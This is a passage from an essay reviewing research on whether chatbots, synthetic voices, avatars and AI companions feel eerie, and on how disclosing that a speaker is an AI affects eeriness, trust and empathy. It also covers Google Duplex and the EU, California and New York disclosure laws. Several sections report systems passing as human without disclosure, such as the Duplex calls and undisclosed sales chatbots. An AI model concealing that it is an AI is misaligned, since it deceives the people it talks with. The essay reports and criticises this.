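The table covers actual danger, however, which does not settle what people feel. Someone may watch the Emma clip with baseless fear, and someone else may send money to the flawless clone without any fear. To show that eeriness and fear differ, a researcher would need people who fear a machine without finding it eerie, and people who find it eerie without fearing it. The first group is easy to find. A person who worries that software will take her job need not find a spreadsheet eerie. The second group probably exists, but its members could not feel even the vague sense of danger that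 McAndrew and Koehnke describe, and no existing questionnaire can rule that out.

Eeriness and fear of harm differ most clearly in how they feel. People who have watched something uncanny answer an eight-item questionnaire differently from people who have watched something frightening. Both feelings are unpleasant, and they often occur together, as they do for Fred Madison in *Lost Highway*.

The causes of eeriness and fear of harm overlap more than the feelings themselves do. A clear physical danger causes fear without eeriness, and a machine that seems to feel can cause eeriness without much increase in perceived harm. But when people cannot tell whether there is a danger, theories that trace eeriness to threat make the same predictions as theories that trace it to apparent impossibility. Evidence from children counts against the idea that eeriness is an inborn alarm, and the weak link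 between eeriness and anxiety counts against treating it as general nervousness. Disgust remains a plausible source of part of the feeling, especially when the eerie thing looks injured, ill or dead.

The two feelings also tend to lead to different behaviour. Frightened people try to get away or to remove the threat. Pauketat and colleagues' participants who thought AI more harmful were also more likely to support banning advanced forms of it (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). People respond to eerie things in more mixed ways. Visitors stay in the waxworks, and people keep talking to Emma. Strait and colleagues' participants stopped looking at pictures of the eeriest robots early more often than at pictures of ordinary ones, but they still viewed more than half of those eeriest pictures to the end. Benjamin, a fan of horror films, told Vail that she prefers the sense that something strange is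 going on, as when a character's eyes blink sideways, to jump scares.

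## Whether assistants and companions provoke the aversion

Most experiments on eeriness have shown people still pictures of robots or descriptions of hypothetical machines. People who use AI systems today mostly read text, sometimes listen to speech, and occasionally watch a generated face. Many also keep using these systems for months, while most experiments end within an hour. The findings on robot faces apply poorly to text and recorded speech, and somewhat better to moving faces.

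### Chatbots that only write

In 2019 Ciechanowski and colleagues compared a text-only chatbot with one that also had an avatar, an on-screen figure representing it. According to Kishnani's 2025 MIT master's thesis, *The Uncanny Valley: An Empirical Study*, the text-only version seems to have drawn fewer negative reactions. Kishnani doubts that this holds for newer chatbots. Chatbots in 2019 wrote so unlike people that they may not have been humanlike enough to be uncanny.

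Kishnani recruited 60 MIT graduate students and gave each of them one of three chat partners. One was the language model GPT-4o, told to talk like a human being who can eat, see and breathe. Another was GPT-4o with the instruction "Converse like you are human but not quite. Be in the uncanny valley." The third was Kishnani, who typed the replies. Participants then filled in the Godspeed questionnaire.

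| Average rating | "Uncanny" chatbot | Humanlike chatbot | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 2.20 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Likeability | 3.37 | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.07 | 3.62 | 3.94 |
| Feeling of safety | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

Kishnani's table does not show an uncanny valley in text, although Kishnani concludes that there is one. In a valley, people like the uncanny partner less than something less humanlike. Here the least humanlike partner was also the least liked, and liking rose with human likeness. Testing for a valley would have required adding a plainly mechanical chatbot, to see whether people liked it better than the "uncanny" one. Kishnani did not measure eeriness, and the closest measure, the feeling of safety, hardly differed between the partners.

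Participants' comments suggest that the "uncanny" chatbot came across as odd more than eerie. They called its language flowery, poetic and too formal, and one was put off by its opening line, "It's curious you're here. What strange thoughts could we possibly exchange today?" None of the 20 people who talked to it took it for a human. GPT-4o seems to have played a mysterious stranger because the prompt more or less asked for one. That is different from imitating a human and narrowly failing. The humanlike version did imitate a human, and participants liked it almost as well as Kishnani. With 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a mild dislike.

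In the first experiment of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own languages, about everyday matters such as food. They knew that it was a chatbot. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it humanlike and 75 per cent rated it conscious. Even so, 76 per cent said they would prefer a chatbot that was even more humanlike, which would be surprising if machines that seem to have minds unnerve people.

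The high rating for consciousness probably means less than it appears to. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words why the chatbot had or had not seemed human, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, a soul, morality or warmth. People wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Someone can tick "conscious" on a questionnaire without having had the passing impression of a mind that Gray and Wegner's theory requires. The researchers had also barred the chatbot from claiming a body or emotions, so it never said the sort of thing that, according to the theory, unsettles people.

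In the second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries met one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers gave some versions a humanlike surface style, with a human name, a human emoji, informal language and an uneven typing speed, and separately varied how warm and sociable the chatbot was. The version with both humanlike features scored 0.39 points higher for human likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. People also sent it 0.25 standard deviations more messages. The two versions did equally well in a game where people could entrust points to the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not ask about eeriness either, but people do not usually write more to a conversation partner that repels them.

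The preference for humanlike chatbots looks weaker when people compare actual answers. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built a measure of how humanlike a piece of text sounds. They used an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely the text is to follow "He said" or "She said", and how likely it is to follow "It said":

humanlike tone(s) = ln [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ]

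Cheng and colleagues used GPT-2's probabilities to score how humanlike a text is. "Hello!" gets a positive score, and a line of computer code a negative one. They scored more than 400,000 examples from collections in which people had chosen between two answers to the same request. On average, people had chosen the less humanlike answer. In the collection with the widest gap, the average scores were 0.04 apart. Because the scale is logarithmic, this makes the chosen answers about 4 per cent less humanlike. For greetings, people may prefer the more humanlike answer, but that difference was not significant.

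The four per cent gap is small, and comparing two averages cannot reveal a valley, because a dip in the middle and a gentle slope could both produce the same gap. Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to sound less humanlike. People preferred its answers 40 per cent of the time and the original model's 36 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference either.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Many liked the plainer answers because they got to the point. One wrote about the other answers, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", and another disliked an AI that pretended to care. The AI's claims to have feelings annoyed these people because they thought the claims were false. Their annoyance is closer to Freud's grudge against a storyteller who tries to deceive him than to eeriness.

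These results are compatible. Most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants wanted a chatbot that converses well, keeps up and understands them. Cheng and colleagues measured tone, which depends heavily on the word "I" and on friendly phrases, and many of their examples were requests for information or code. Someone may want a chatbot that follows a conversation as a friend would, but not one that says it is happy to help.

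Users may find other things about chatbots unsettling. *Conformity, Comfortability, and Chatbots* (Reitter, 2026) cites a study by Skjuve and colleagues in which a chatbot seemed more uncanny as its messages became more ambiguous. *The Quasi-Creature and the Uncanny Valley of Agency* (Manhaes, Miller and Schroeder, 2025) proposes that comfort drops sharply when a system that seems able to act intelligently fails erratically, for instance by writing elegant verse and then contradicting itself a few paragraphs later. The evidence comes from 37 people at a three-hour workshop in an art and design university, where those who found the AI less efficient were more frustrated. People also get frustrated with inefficient tools that don't seem intelligent, so this finding doesn't show that erratic failures feel eerie. Testing the proposal would require comparing two systems of equal ability, one consistent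 and the other erratic.

An assistant might also seem creepy if it mentions, unasked, something its user told it months ago. This would have more to do with the dread of mind-reading robots than with human likeness. A four-minute chat cannot test this, because the chatbot has no earlier conversations to bring up.

### Voices

Studies of recorded voices have clearer results, and they go against Mori's curve. For *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, Schreibelmayr and Mara played 163 people in Austria a talk about the history and workings of robots. Each person heard one of five voices for a little over two minutes and rated it on five-point scales.

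| Voice | Human likeness | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|
| A real woman | 3.85 | 2.14 |
| Amazon's synthetic voice | 2.19 | 2.41 |
| An older Microsoft voice | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| Amazon's voice at a higher pitch | 1.65 | 3.32 |
| Amazon's voice with a metallic echo | 1.52 | 3.45 |

Listeners found the voice less eerie at every step towards a human one. The researchers told everyone that they were hearing a new service robot, and had removed the sound of the woman's breathing to make this believable. So the least eerie voice was an entirely human one that listeners believed was a machine's. This makes it less likely that Mark Hachman ended his conversation with Maya merely because a voice he knew to be artificial sounded human. Unlike the voice in the study, which gave a lecture on robotics, Maya hesitated, lowered its voice and reminded him of someone.

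However, no voice in the table scored between 2.19 and 3.85 for human likeness, roughly where Mori would have put the valley. *The Human Takes It All* (Kühne, Fischer and Zhou, 2020) has a similar limitation. In that study, 95 adults heard short clips of IBM's Watson, the robot Sophia and a real woman, all speaking lines from Sophia's interviews, including one about taking over the world. The more humanlike a voice and its speaker seemed, the less eerie people found the speaker. But the data were collected in 2018 and early 2019, and synthetic voices have improved a great deal since.

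Newer AI voices seem to have passed the uncanny valley, because listeners who mistake a voice for a real person's have no flaw to recoil from. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners recognised an AI-generated voice only about 60 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of the time, they thought a clone and the person it copied were the same speaker. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared clones with real voices and found no sign that people hear the clones as more human.

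An uncanny valley could still exist between the synthetic voices of 2019 and the clones of 2025, among voices that are very good copies but slightly off. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) cites work by Do and colleagues on speech with nearly human rhythm and intonation, in which small irregularities can cause discomfort or distrust. That agrees with Diel and Lewis's finding about distorted voices. It also suggests that recordings make synthetic voices seem better than they would in conversation. Someone can pick a good recording and play it to everyone, whereas a voice in conversation has to time its replies, react to interruptions and handle odd requests, like the one Emma answered with garbled screams.

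### Generated faces and moving avatars

AI-generated still faces have already reached the human end of Mori's axis. Lavan and colleagues mention that people have judged them to be more human than photographs of real people, an effect called hyperrealism. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a paper on AI-generated mindfulness exercises, describes one proposed cause, in which people who do not know that a face is artificial mistake features particular to generated faces for signs that it is real. Such a face cannot unsettle anyone by looking almost human, though people may feel differently once they learn it is artificial.

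Less convincing AI-generated pictures may still provoke the aversion. In a second experiment, Kishnani had 56 people rank pictures for strangeness, using photographs of real people and images that Stable Diffusion had generated at several levels of realism. Very realistic and openly stylised pictures seemed less strange than those in between. This pattern resembles an uncanny valley, but Kishnani had written the prompts to produce uncanniness at the intermediate levels, so Lay and colleagues' warning about circular reasoning applies. The rankings also measured strangeness, and a picture can be strange without being eerie.

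Faces that move and talk have done worse in experiments than voices alone. *Agent vs. Avatar* (2021) compared six animated conversational characters, four from the researchers' own project and two made with commercial software. Eeriness fell at first as the characters became more humanlike, and then rose. Across all six, the correlation between human likeness and eeriness was 0.57. In *Robot Voices in Daily Life* it was −0.57, meaning that more humanlike voices tended to be less eerie.

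A talking face has to match its lips to its words, move its eyes at the right moments and hold an expression that suits what it is saying, while a voice can go wrong in far fewer ways. Perceptual mismatch and deviation sensitivity would both predict more eeriness from the face. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questionnaires and the characters date from 2021 or earlier. Because all six characters were computer-made, the experiment also could not show whether eeriness falls again when a character is as convincing as a filmed person.

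Other studies of avatars have had conflicting results. The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) describes work by Seymour and colleagues, whose participants preferred a realistic human avatar to caricatures and found it more trustworthy. But the researchers did not assign participants to avatars at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, which Reitter summarises, participants found a more humanlike chatbot avatar eerier and trusted it less when it did not resemble a celebrity. Human likeness alone does not explain why resembling a celebrity would matter. Perhaps a famous face helps viewers understand what they are looking at.

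Reitter's thesis suggests that the small profile picture beside a chatbot hardly matters in a short text chat. How much people liked the chatbot overall correlated mainly with how much they liked what it wrote. The pictures did not include photographs of real people, so the test had little chance of finding the second rise in Mori's curve. But it should still have detected a strong aversion to the pictures.

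### How many people use companions

Many people have an emotional relationship with AI, or something close to it. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82 per cent had used AI to look something up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one.

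Using a chatbot as a companion is different from being attached to one. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. A survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, comes closer to measuring attachment. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that over a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries had an AI companion, and that most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of American internet users over 18 have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

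Reitter reports that traffic in the entertainment category on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps to language models, rose in a year from 121 billion to 680 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Most of that category consists of chatbots that play characters. Reitter also cites research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people most commonly use AI companions for emotional and social support and that many users regard theirs as a friend or romantic partner.

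These figures rule out one strong claim, that conversational AI repels nearly everyone. They are much weaker evidence that it unsettles hardly anyone.

### Why heavy use does not settle the matter

People who find a thing eerie tend not to use it, so its users are a poor sample of how people in general feel about it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all young people find AI companions eerie. If 15 per cent of that half and 51 per cent of the other half have tried one, then 33 per cent have tried one overall, as in Gallup's survey. Only 23 per cent of those users would find companions eerie (0.5 × 0.15 / 0.33), so a survey of users would understate the aversion by more than half. The overall figure of 33 per cent would be the same if nobody found companions eerie and two thirds of young people were uninterested.

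Some people did express reservations when asked about the idea of a machine companion. Schreibelmayr and Mara's listeners rated how acceptable they would find the talking robot in several roles. Giving information and directions scored 4.07 out of 5, and companionship scored lowest, at 1.68. Robots with more humanlike voices were more acceptable in every role, so the low score for companionship more likely reflects an objection to having a machine as a companion than a reaction to its voice. People can hold that objection without finding anything eerie, and they may drop it once machine companions are common.

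The design of popular companions is another reason for caution in treating their heavy use as evidence against the uncanny valley. Reitter left photographs of real people out of the experiment because most profile pictures on some of the most popular companion sites are artistic renderings. Users of those sites are mostly exchanging text with a character shown as a drawing, which is close to the likeable, clearly nonhuman figure that Mori recommended in 1970. If the makers of companions have learned to avoid near-human faces, or if sites that used them lost their customers, one would expect heavy use even if the uncanny valley is real. Heavy use of a photorealistic avatar such as Emma would be better evidence against it.

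People also put up with unease to get something they want. Gallup found that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and a lonely person may accept a companion that is sometimes creepy. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

People may also find it easy to confide in a chatbot because it is obviously not a person. On most theories of the uncanny, users who confide in it for that reason have no cause to find it eerie, because they have no expectation that it is a person for it to violate.

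### What repeated contact does

Eeriness may wear off with repeated exposure. *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, an exploratory study of physical robots, found that a robot became less eerie to people who met it several times, whether it looked like a person or a machine. It is much less clear whether the same happens with chatbots. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the effects their own study found in four minutes.

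Comparisons between experienced and inexperienced users offer a little indirect evidence that contact with AI does not greatly change people's reactions to it. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI more did not rate the chatbot as more or less humanlike than others did. Cheng and colleagues found that familiarity with language models did not explain how humanlike people wanted answers to be. But neither study measured eeriness, and heavy users may have differed from light users before they began using AI.

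Theories of eeriness differ on how regular use should affect the feeling. Jentsch thought that people lose it as they connect a strange thing to ideas they already have, so regular users should grow calm. Diel's theory of deviation sensitivity implies that they should also become more sensitive to small changes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year knows how it jokes, how long its answers are and what it calls her. If the company replaces the underlying model and the companion changes slightly, she should find it eerie, while a newcomer would notice nothing. Both effects could occur in the same person, who might find the companion ordinary on most days and very wrong after an update.

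The aversion is hard to measure because the people who feel it most strongly will stop using the product. If 50 of 100 new users rate a companion 4 out of 5 for eeriness and the other 50 rate it 2, the average is 3. If 30 of the first group then quit and nobody changes their rating, the average among the remaining 70 is about 2.6. The companion would seem to have become less eerie even though no one had got used to it. To avoid this error, researchers would have to keep surveying people who had stopped using the companion.

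### Differences between people and countries

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, ratings of how human a chatbot seemed rose with age and then declined, peaking at about 48, going by their published coefficients. Men and women gave similar ratings. Gender may matter more for voices, since the women in Kühne and colleagues' study rated synthetic voices more favourably than the men did on most scales. Listeners' attitudes to robots made almost no difference to the voice ratings, which fits with Strait and colleagues' study, which did not find a link between disliking robots and finding them eerie.

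Responses to AI differ more between countries. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human likeness at 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In Gallup's survey, only 20 per cent of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least once a day, against about 35 per cent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 per cent in Brazil. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends called the relationship high in quality, compared with only 12 per cent of Poles with AI friends.

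Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike design made people in Brazil more eager to use a chatbot again, more inclined to see it as a friend and more trusting. In Japan, the version with a humanlike surface style but no added warmth lowered all three. This is close to the opposite of what writers often suppose, which is that Japan is especially welcoming to humanlike machines, as shown by the Buddhist funerals held there for Sony's robot dogs. The researchers suggest that people used to humanlike machines may expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic, and tentatively call this an uncanny valley effect.

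The version that Japanese participants disliked had a human name, emojis and casual language, but kept to factual conversation. The mismatch between its friendly manner and its factual conversation could explain the reaction, as could ordinary annoyance at a stranger who is too familiar. Human likeness itself is a less convincing cause, because Japanese participants did not find even the version with both kinds of humanlike feature significantly more humanlike than the plain one.

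The result may also be partly due to chance. Each country had about 100 people for each version, and the researchers made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three humanlike versions on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would look significant at the usual threshold even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. Three related drops in one country are stronger evidence than one would be, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these comparisons exploratory. Mathur and colleagues found an uncanny valley for robot faces at six sites, but all were in Europe or the United States.

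## What telling people that they face an AI does to the feeling

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants knew from the start that they were chatting with a machine. Outside experiments, people may find out halfway through a conversation, afterwards or never. Several places now legally require disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Theories of the uncanny differ on whether disclosure should calm or unsettle people.

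### Two opposite predictions

If eeriness comes from doubt, as Jentsch thought, disclosure should end it. Someone who hears an odd voice on the phone and wonders what is speaking should relax on learning that it is an automated assistant. But disclosure should cause eeriness if the feeling comes from knowing that a lifelike thing is not human, because a listener who took the voice for a person had no reason to feel uneasy before being told.

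Mori's prosthetic hand supports the second prediction, since it passes for real until a handshake reveals that it is artificial. Windsor goes further and thinks that even a perfect copy of a person may be uncanny to someone who knows what it is. He recalls Lewis, a character in Hoffmann's story "Automata", who as a child ran crying from an exhibition of waxworks. The adult Lewis still gets a "horrible, eerie, shuddery feeling" in such places, though he can hardly doubt that the figures are wax.

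The person who shakes the prosthetic hand in Mori's example mistakes it for a real one and then finds out, whereas Lewis makes no mistake. So the unease might also come from learning that one was wrong. The table shows what each account predicts for a voice that could pass for human.

| Source of the eeriness | Disclosure at the start | Disclosure at the end | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about what is speaking | No eeriness | Any eeriness stops | Eeriness for as long as the listener wonders |
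| Knowing that it is not human | Eeriness throughout | Eeriness begins | No eeriness |
| Discovering a mistake | No eeriness | Eeriness begins | No eeriness |

An experiment with all three groups could distinguish between the accounts. Most researchers have instead labeled identical material either "AI" or "human". This design tests only whether knowing that something is AI causes eeriness, because both labels remove the doubt and leave no mistake to discover.

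### Experiments that measured eeriness

Cheng and Nam (2026), in *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, showed 200 Americans an AI-generated picture of a woman modelling a black dress or a black T-shirt. The caption said either that the model was AI-generated or, falsely, that she was human. Participants rated how creepy, eerie and unnatural she was. The average rating was 3.76 with the human caption and 4.96 with the AI caption, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations.

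The pictures were identical with and without the AI caption, but the caption's effect came almost entirely from the dress, where it raised the eeriness rating from 3.97 to 5.91. For the T-shirt, the rating rose from 3.54 to 4.01, which was not significant. If knowing that the model was not real were enough to make her eerie, the caption would probably have raised both ratings by similar amounts. Cheng and Nam reason that shoppers use the model to imagine themselves in a dress, while they judge a T-shirt on its quality. That would better explain why shoppers were disappointed by the picture of the dress than why they found it eerie.

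The eeriness ratings may also have measured general dislike, and one of their terms, "unnatural", nearly restates the AI caption. In Cheng and Nam's analysis, the caption, the eeriness ratings and two kinds of worry about the purchase together explained 94 per cent of the variance in whether people would express themselves through the product. Questionnaires rarely produce such a high figure unless people answer all the unfavourable questions in much the same way.

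In earlier experiments, Stein and Ohler's participants found virtual characters eerier if they believed AI controlled them, but Ratajczyk found no such difference. Schreibelmayr and Mara came closest to testing Windsor's perfect replica, because one of their five voices was a real woman's that listeners took for a robot's. It was also the least eerie. No group knew the voice was human, so believing it was a robot's may still have added some eeriness, but not enough to make it eerier than the flawed voices.

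Other research favours the first prediction. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes studies in which chatbots that impersonated a real person could set off an uncanny valley effect, even when they were empathetic and sociable. It adds that the eeriness did not appear when the chatbot openly identified itself as a language model. Doubt about whether the chatbot was human would explain this, but so would dislike of impersonation.

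Disclosure may also change how people interpret a machine's faults. *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers* (Texas A&M, 2026) describes a survey of 340 British adults who had booked hotels through chatbots. Inaccurate answers were the flaw most strongly linked to creepiness. That link was weaker when the chatbot identified itself as AI at the start, apparently because users blamed the errors on the technology's limits, but the link between creepiness and seeming dishonesty was stronger. Users may excuse a wrong room price as a machine's error, while a dodged question may look like something the hotel arranged. The survey shows only associations, and "creepy" here may include ordinary annoyance.

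The best test of the discovery account would use people who have just learned that they were talking to an AI. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), researchers had people hold video calls with an AI agent and told them only afterwards that it was not a person. Some had realised within ten seconds, from the facial movements or the lag. Others had taken a minute or two, and some had not realised at all. The researchers asked how long participants had taken to realise and how realistic the agent's appearance, voice and conversation were, but not how eerie it felt to find out.

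### Less trust and less value

Disclosure can lower people's opinion of a machine without making it eerie. In the best-known early example, Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Announcing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchase rates by more than 79.7 per cent.

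According to Luo and colleagues, customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. A customer can make these judgements without feeling uneasy. The effect was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call and when customers had previous experience with AI. The chatbots of 2019 followed highly structured scripts, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about how people respond to current systems.

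An AI label does not always reduce trust. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved readers' views of policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who saw an AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it. Views shifted about one point less among readers who saw an AI label than among those who saw a human label, a gap that could easily be chance. People can find an argument good even when they know a machine wrote it. But an AI label can make a conversation feel worse. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants saw a chatbot as less neutral (by 0.52 standard deviations) and more threatening to their freedom (by 0.26) when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human".

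Emotional support depends more on who is speaking. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak compared replies by AI and by people, with and without accurate labels. Recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, the University of Southern California reports, but the AI's replies were generally better. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by either when both were accurately labelled, so the label roughly cancelled the AI's advantage.

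Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, kept the replies the same and changed only the supposed author. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and read a reply that they believed came from either an AI or another participant. An AI had written every reply, but the human label raised perceived empathy by 0.34 standard deviations.

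Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this with a newer language model and 272 people. The average rating was 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. People would be unlikely to give 8.46 to something that repelled them. Rubin and colleagues' finding on negative emotions could reflect some eeriness, but it could equally reflect sadness or disappointment.

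Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, measured reactions before and after disclosure. Their 120 participants read about Anna, who was in hospital either because she had just had a baby or because she was dying. Her friend Roberta had sent flowers and a warm note. Participants rated the note out of 5, learned who had really written it, and rated it again.

| Real writer | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
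|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |
| A florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |

The florist condition is the most useful part of the experiment, because without it the drop in perceived authenticity for ChatGPT would have been easy to mistake for a reaction to machines. Learning that a florist had written the note made it seem almost exactly as inauthentic as learning that ChatGPT had, and people don't find florists uncanny. Readers were disappointed that Roberta had not found her own words. Dorigoni and Giardino call the drop an "authenticity valley", but they didn't compare writers of increasing human likeness, so they could not have found a dip followed by a recovery.

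### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played developers recordings of a new system, Duplex, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. It said "um" and "mmm hmm" as a person would, and nothing in the calls revealed that it was software. The developers cheered, but WGLT's *Google's New Voice Bot Sounds, Um, Maybe Too Real* (2018) quotes two critics. Zeynep Tufekci, a professor who studies the social effects of technology, called it "horrifying" and deliberate deception. The entrepreneur Anil Dash said that Duplex failed the test of informed consent by design.

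The critics knew the voice was an AI when they heard the recordings. They objected on behalf of the salon and restaurant staff, who may not have found out until later, if at all. Both complaints would apply equally to a human caller who lied about who he was. The reaction therefore resembles the grudge Freud held against writers who had tricked him, though the critics felt it on behalf of others. The public never heard how the staff felt when they found out, and those reactions would have been the evidence about eeriness.

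Some observers also found Duplex creepy. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reports that Scott Huffman, an executive on the Google Assistant team, rejected a proposal to fix this with an obviously robotic voice, saying, "People will probably hang up." He suggested an announcement instead, such as "I'm the Google assistant and I'm calling for a client." Seven weeks after the demonstration, Google said that Duplex would identify itself as automated at the start of calls and say that it was recording them (Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*).

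Announcing that the caller is an AI meets Tufekci and Dash's objection, because the receptionist no longer mistakes it for a person. But the voice is as humanlike as before, so on Windsor's view the call could still be uncanny. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that people might hang up on a machine that announces itself, but a salon has a reason to stay on the line that someone getting a sales call does not.

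### What the law requires

*RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, sorts cases of confusion into three kinds. In service automation, a company uses AI to help customers without saying so, much as Duplex did. In adversarial deception, someone profits from the mistake, for example by using a cloned voice to ask for money. In consensual immersion, people knowingly use AI for companionship or role-play, but their awareness of what it is may fade. Three recent laws treat these situations differently.

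Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty.

California's SB 243, which became law in 2025, covers companion chatbots. According to a California Senate committee's summary, operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose the AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours (LegiScan's *CA SB243*). New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on 5 November 2025, applies regardless of the user's age or whether anyone would be misled (New York Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025)).

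| | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | AI that interacts directly with people | Companion chatbots | AI companions |
| Who must get a notice | Everyone, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI | Users whom the chatbot could mislead, and all known minors | Every user |
| When | By the first interaction | No set time | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day |
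| Reminders | None | Known minors only, at least every three hours of continuing use, with advice to take a break | Every user, at least every three hours of continuing use |

California lawmakers had considered a rule much closer to New York's. An earlier version of SB 243, which went before an Assembly committee, required a notice at the start of every interaction and every three hours, for adults as well as minors. Under the final law, an adult who knows that her companion is software may never see a notice, whereas in New York she gets one every day she uses it.

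Of the three laws, only Article 50 would help a receptionist who answers a call from a system like Duplex, because the other two protect users of AI companions. Even a New Yorker whose general-purpose assistant gradually became her companion, as Vera's did in Massachusetts, might never get a notice under her state's law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service systems and systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

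The EU and New York both require an early notice. If people are unsettled by discovering that they have been talking to an AI, early is the right time, because the notice keeps them from mistaking it for a person. Sellers have a reason to prefer a late notice, because customers in Luo and colleagues' study bought more when disclosure came later. The rule requiring a reminder every three hours will also affect fewer conversations than it seems to, since someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening would rarely, if ever, see one.

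### Whether reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeatedly reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot may be useless or harmful. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support the idea that people would become less attached if they remembered that the chatbot was not human. Campos-Castillo pointed out that many people confide in a chatbot because they believe something that is not human will not judge or tease them. Reminding these users that it is not human would repeat the reason they confide in it, and could add to the distress of those who are already isolated.

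Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, gives a reply in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He grants that users know they are talking to an AI, but argues that they start to treat it as human anyway and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before strong feelings develop. *RealityTest* offers some support, since its category of consensual immersion covers people who knew at first and may become disoriented later. It drew its categories from people's own accounts, in a survey and on Reddit, of times when they had been unsure, so it does not show how common such disorientation is.

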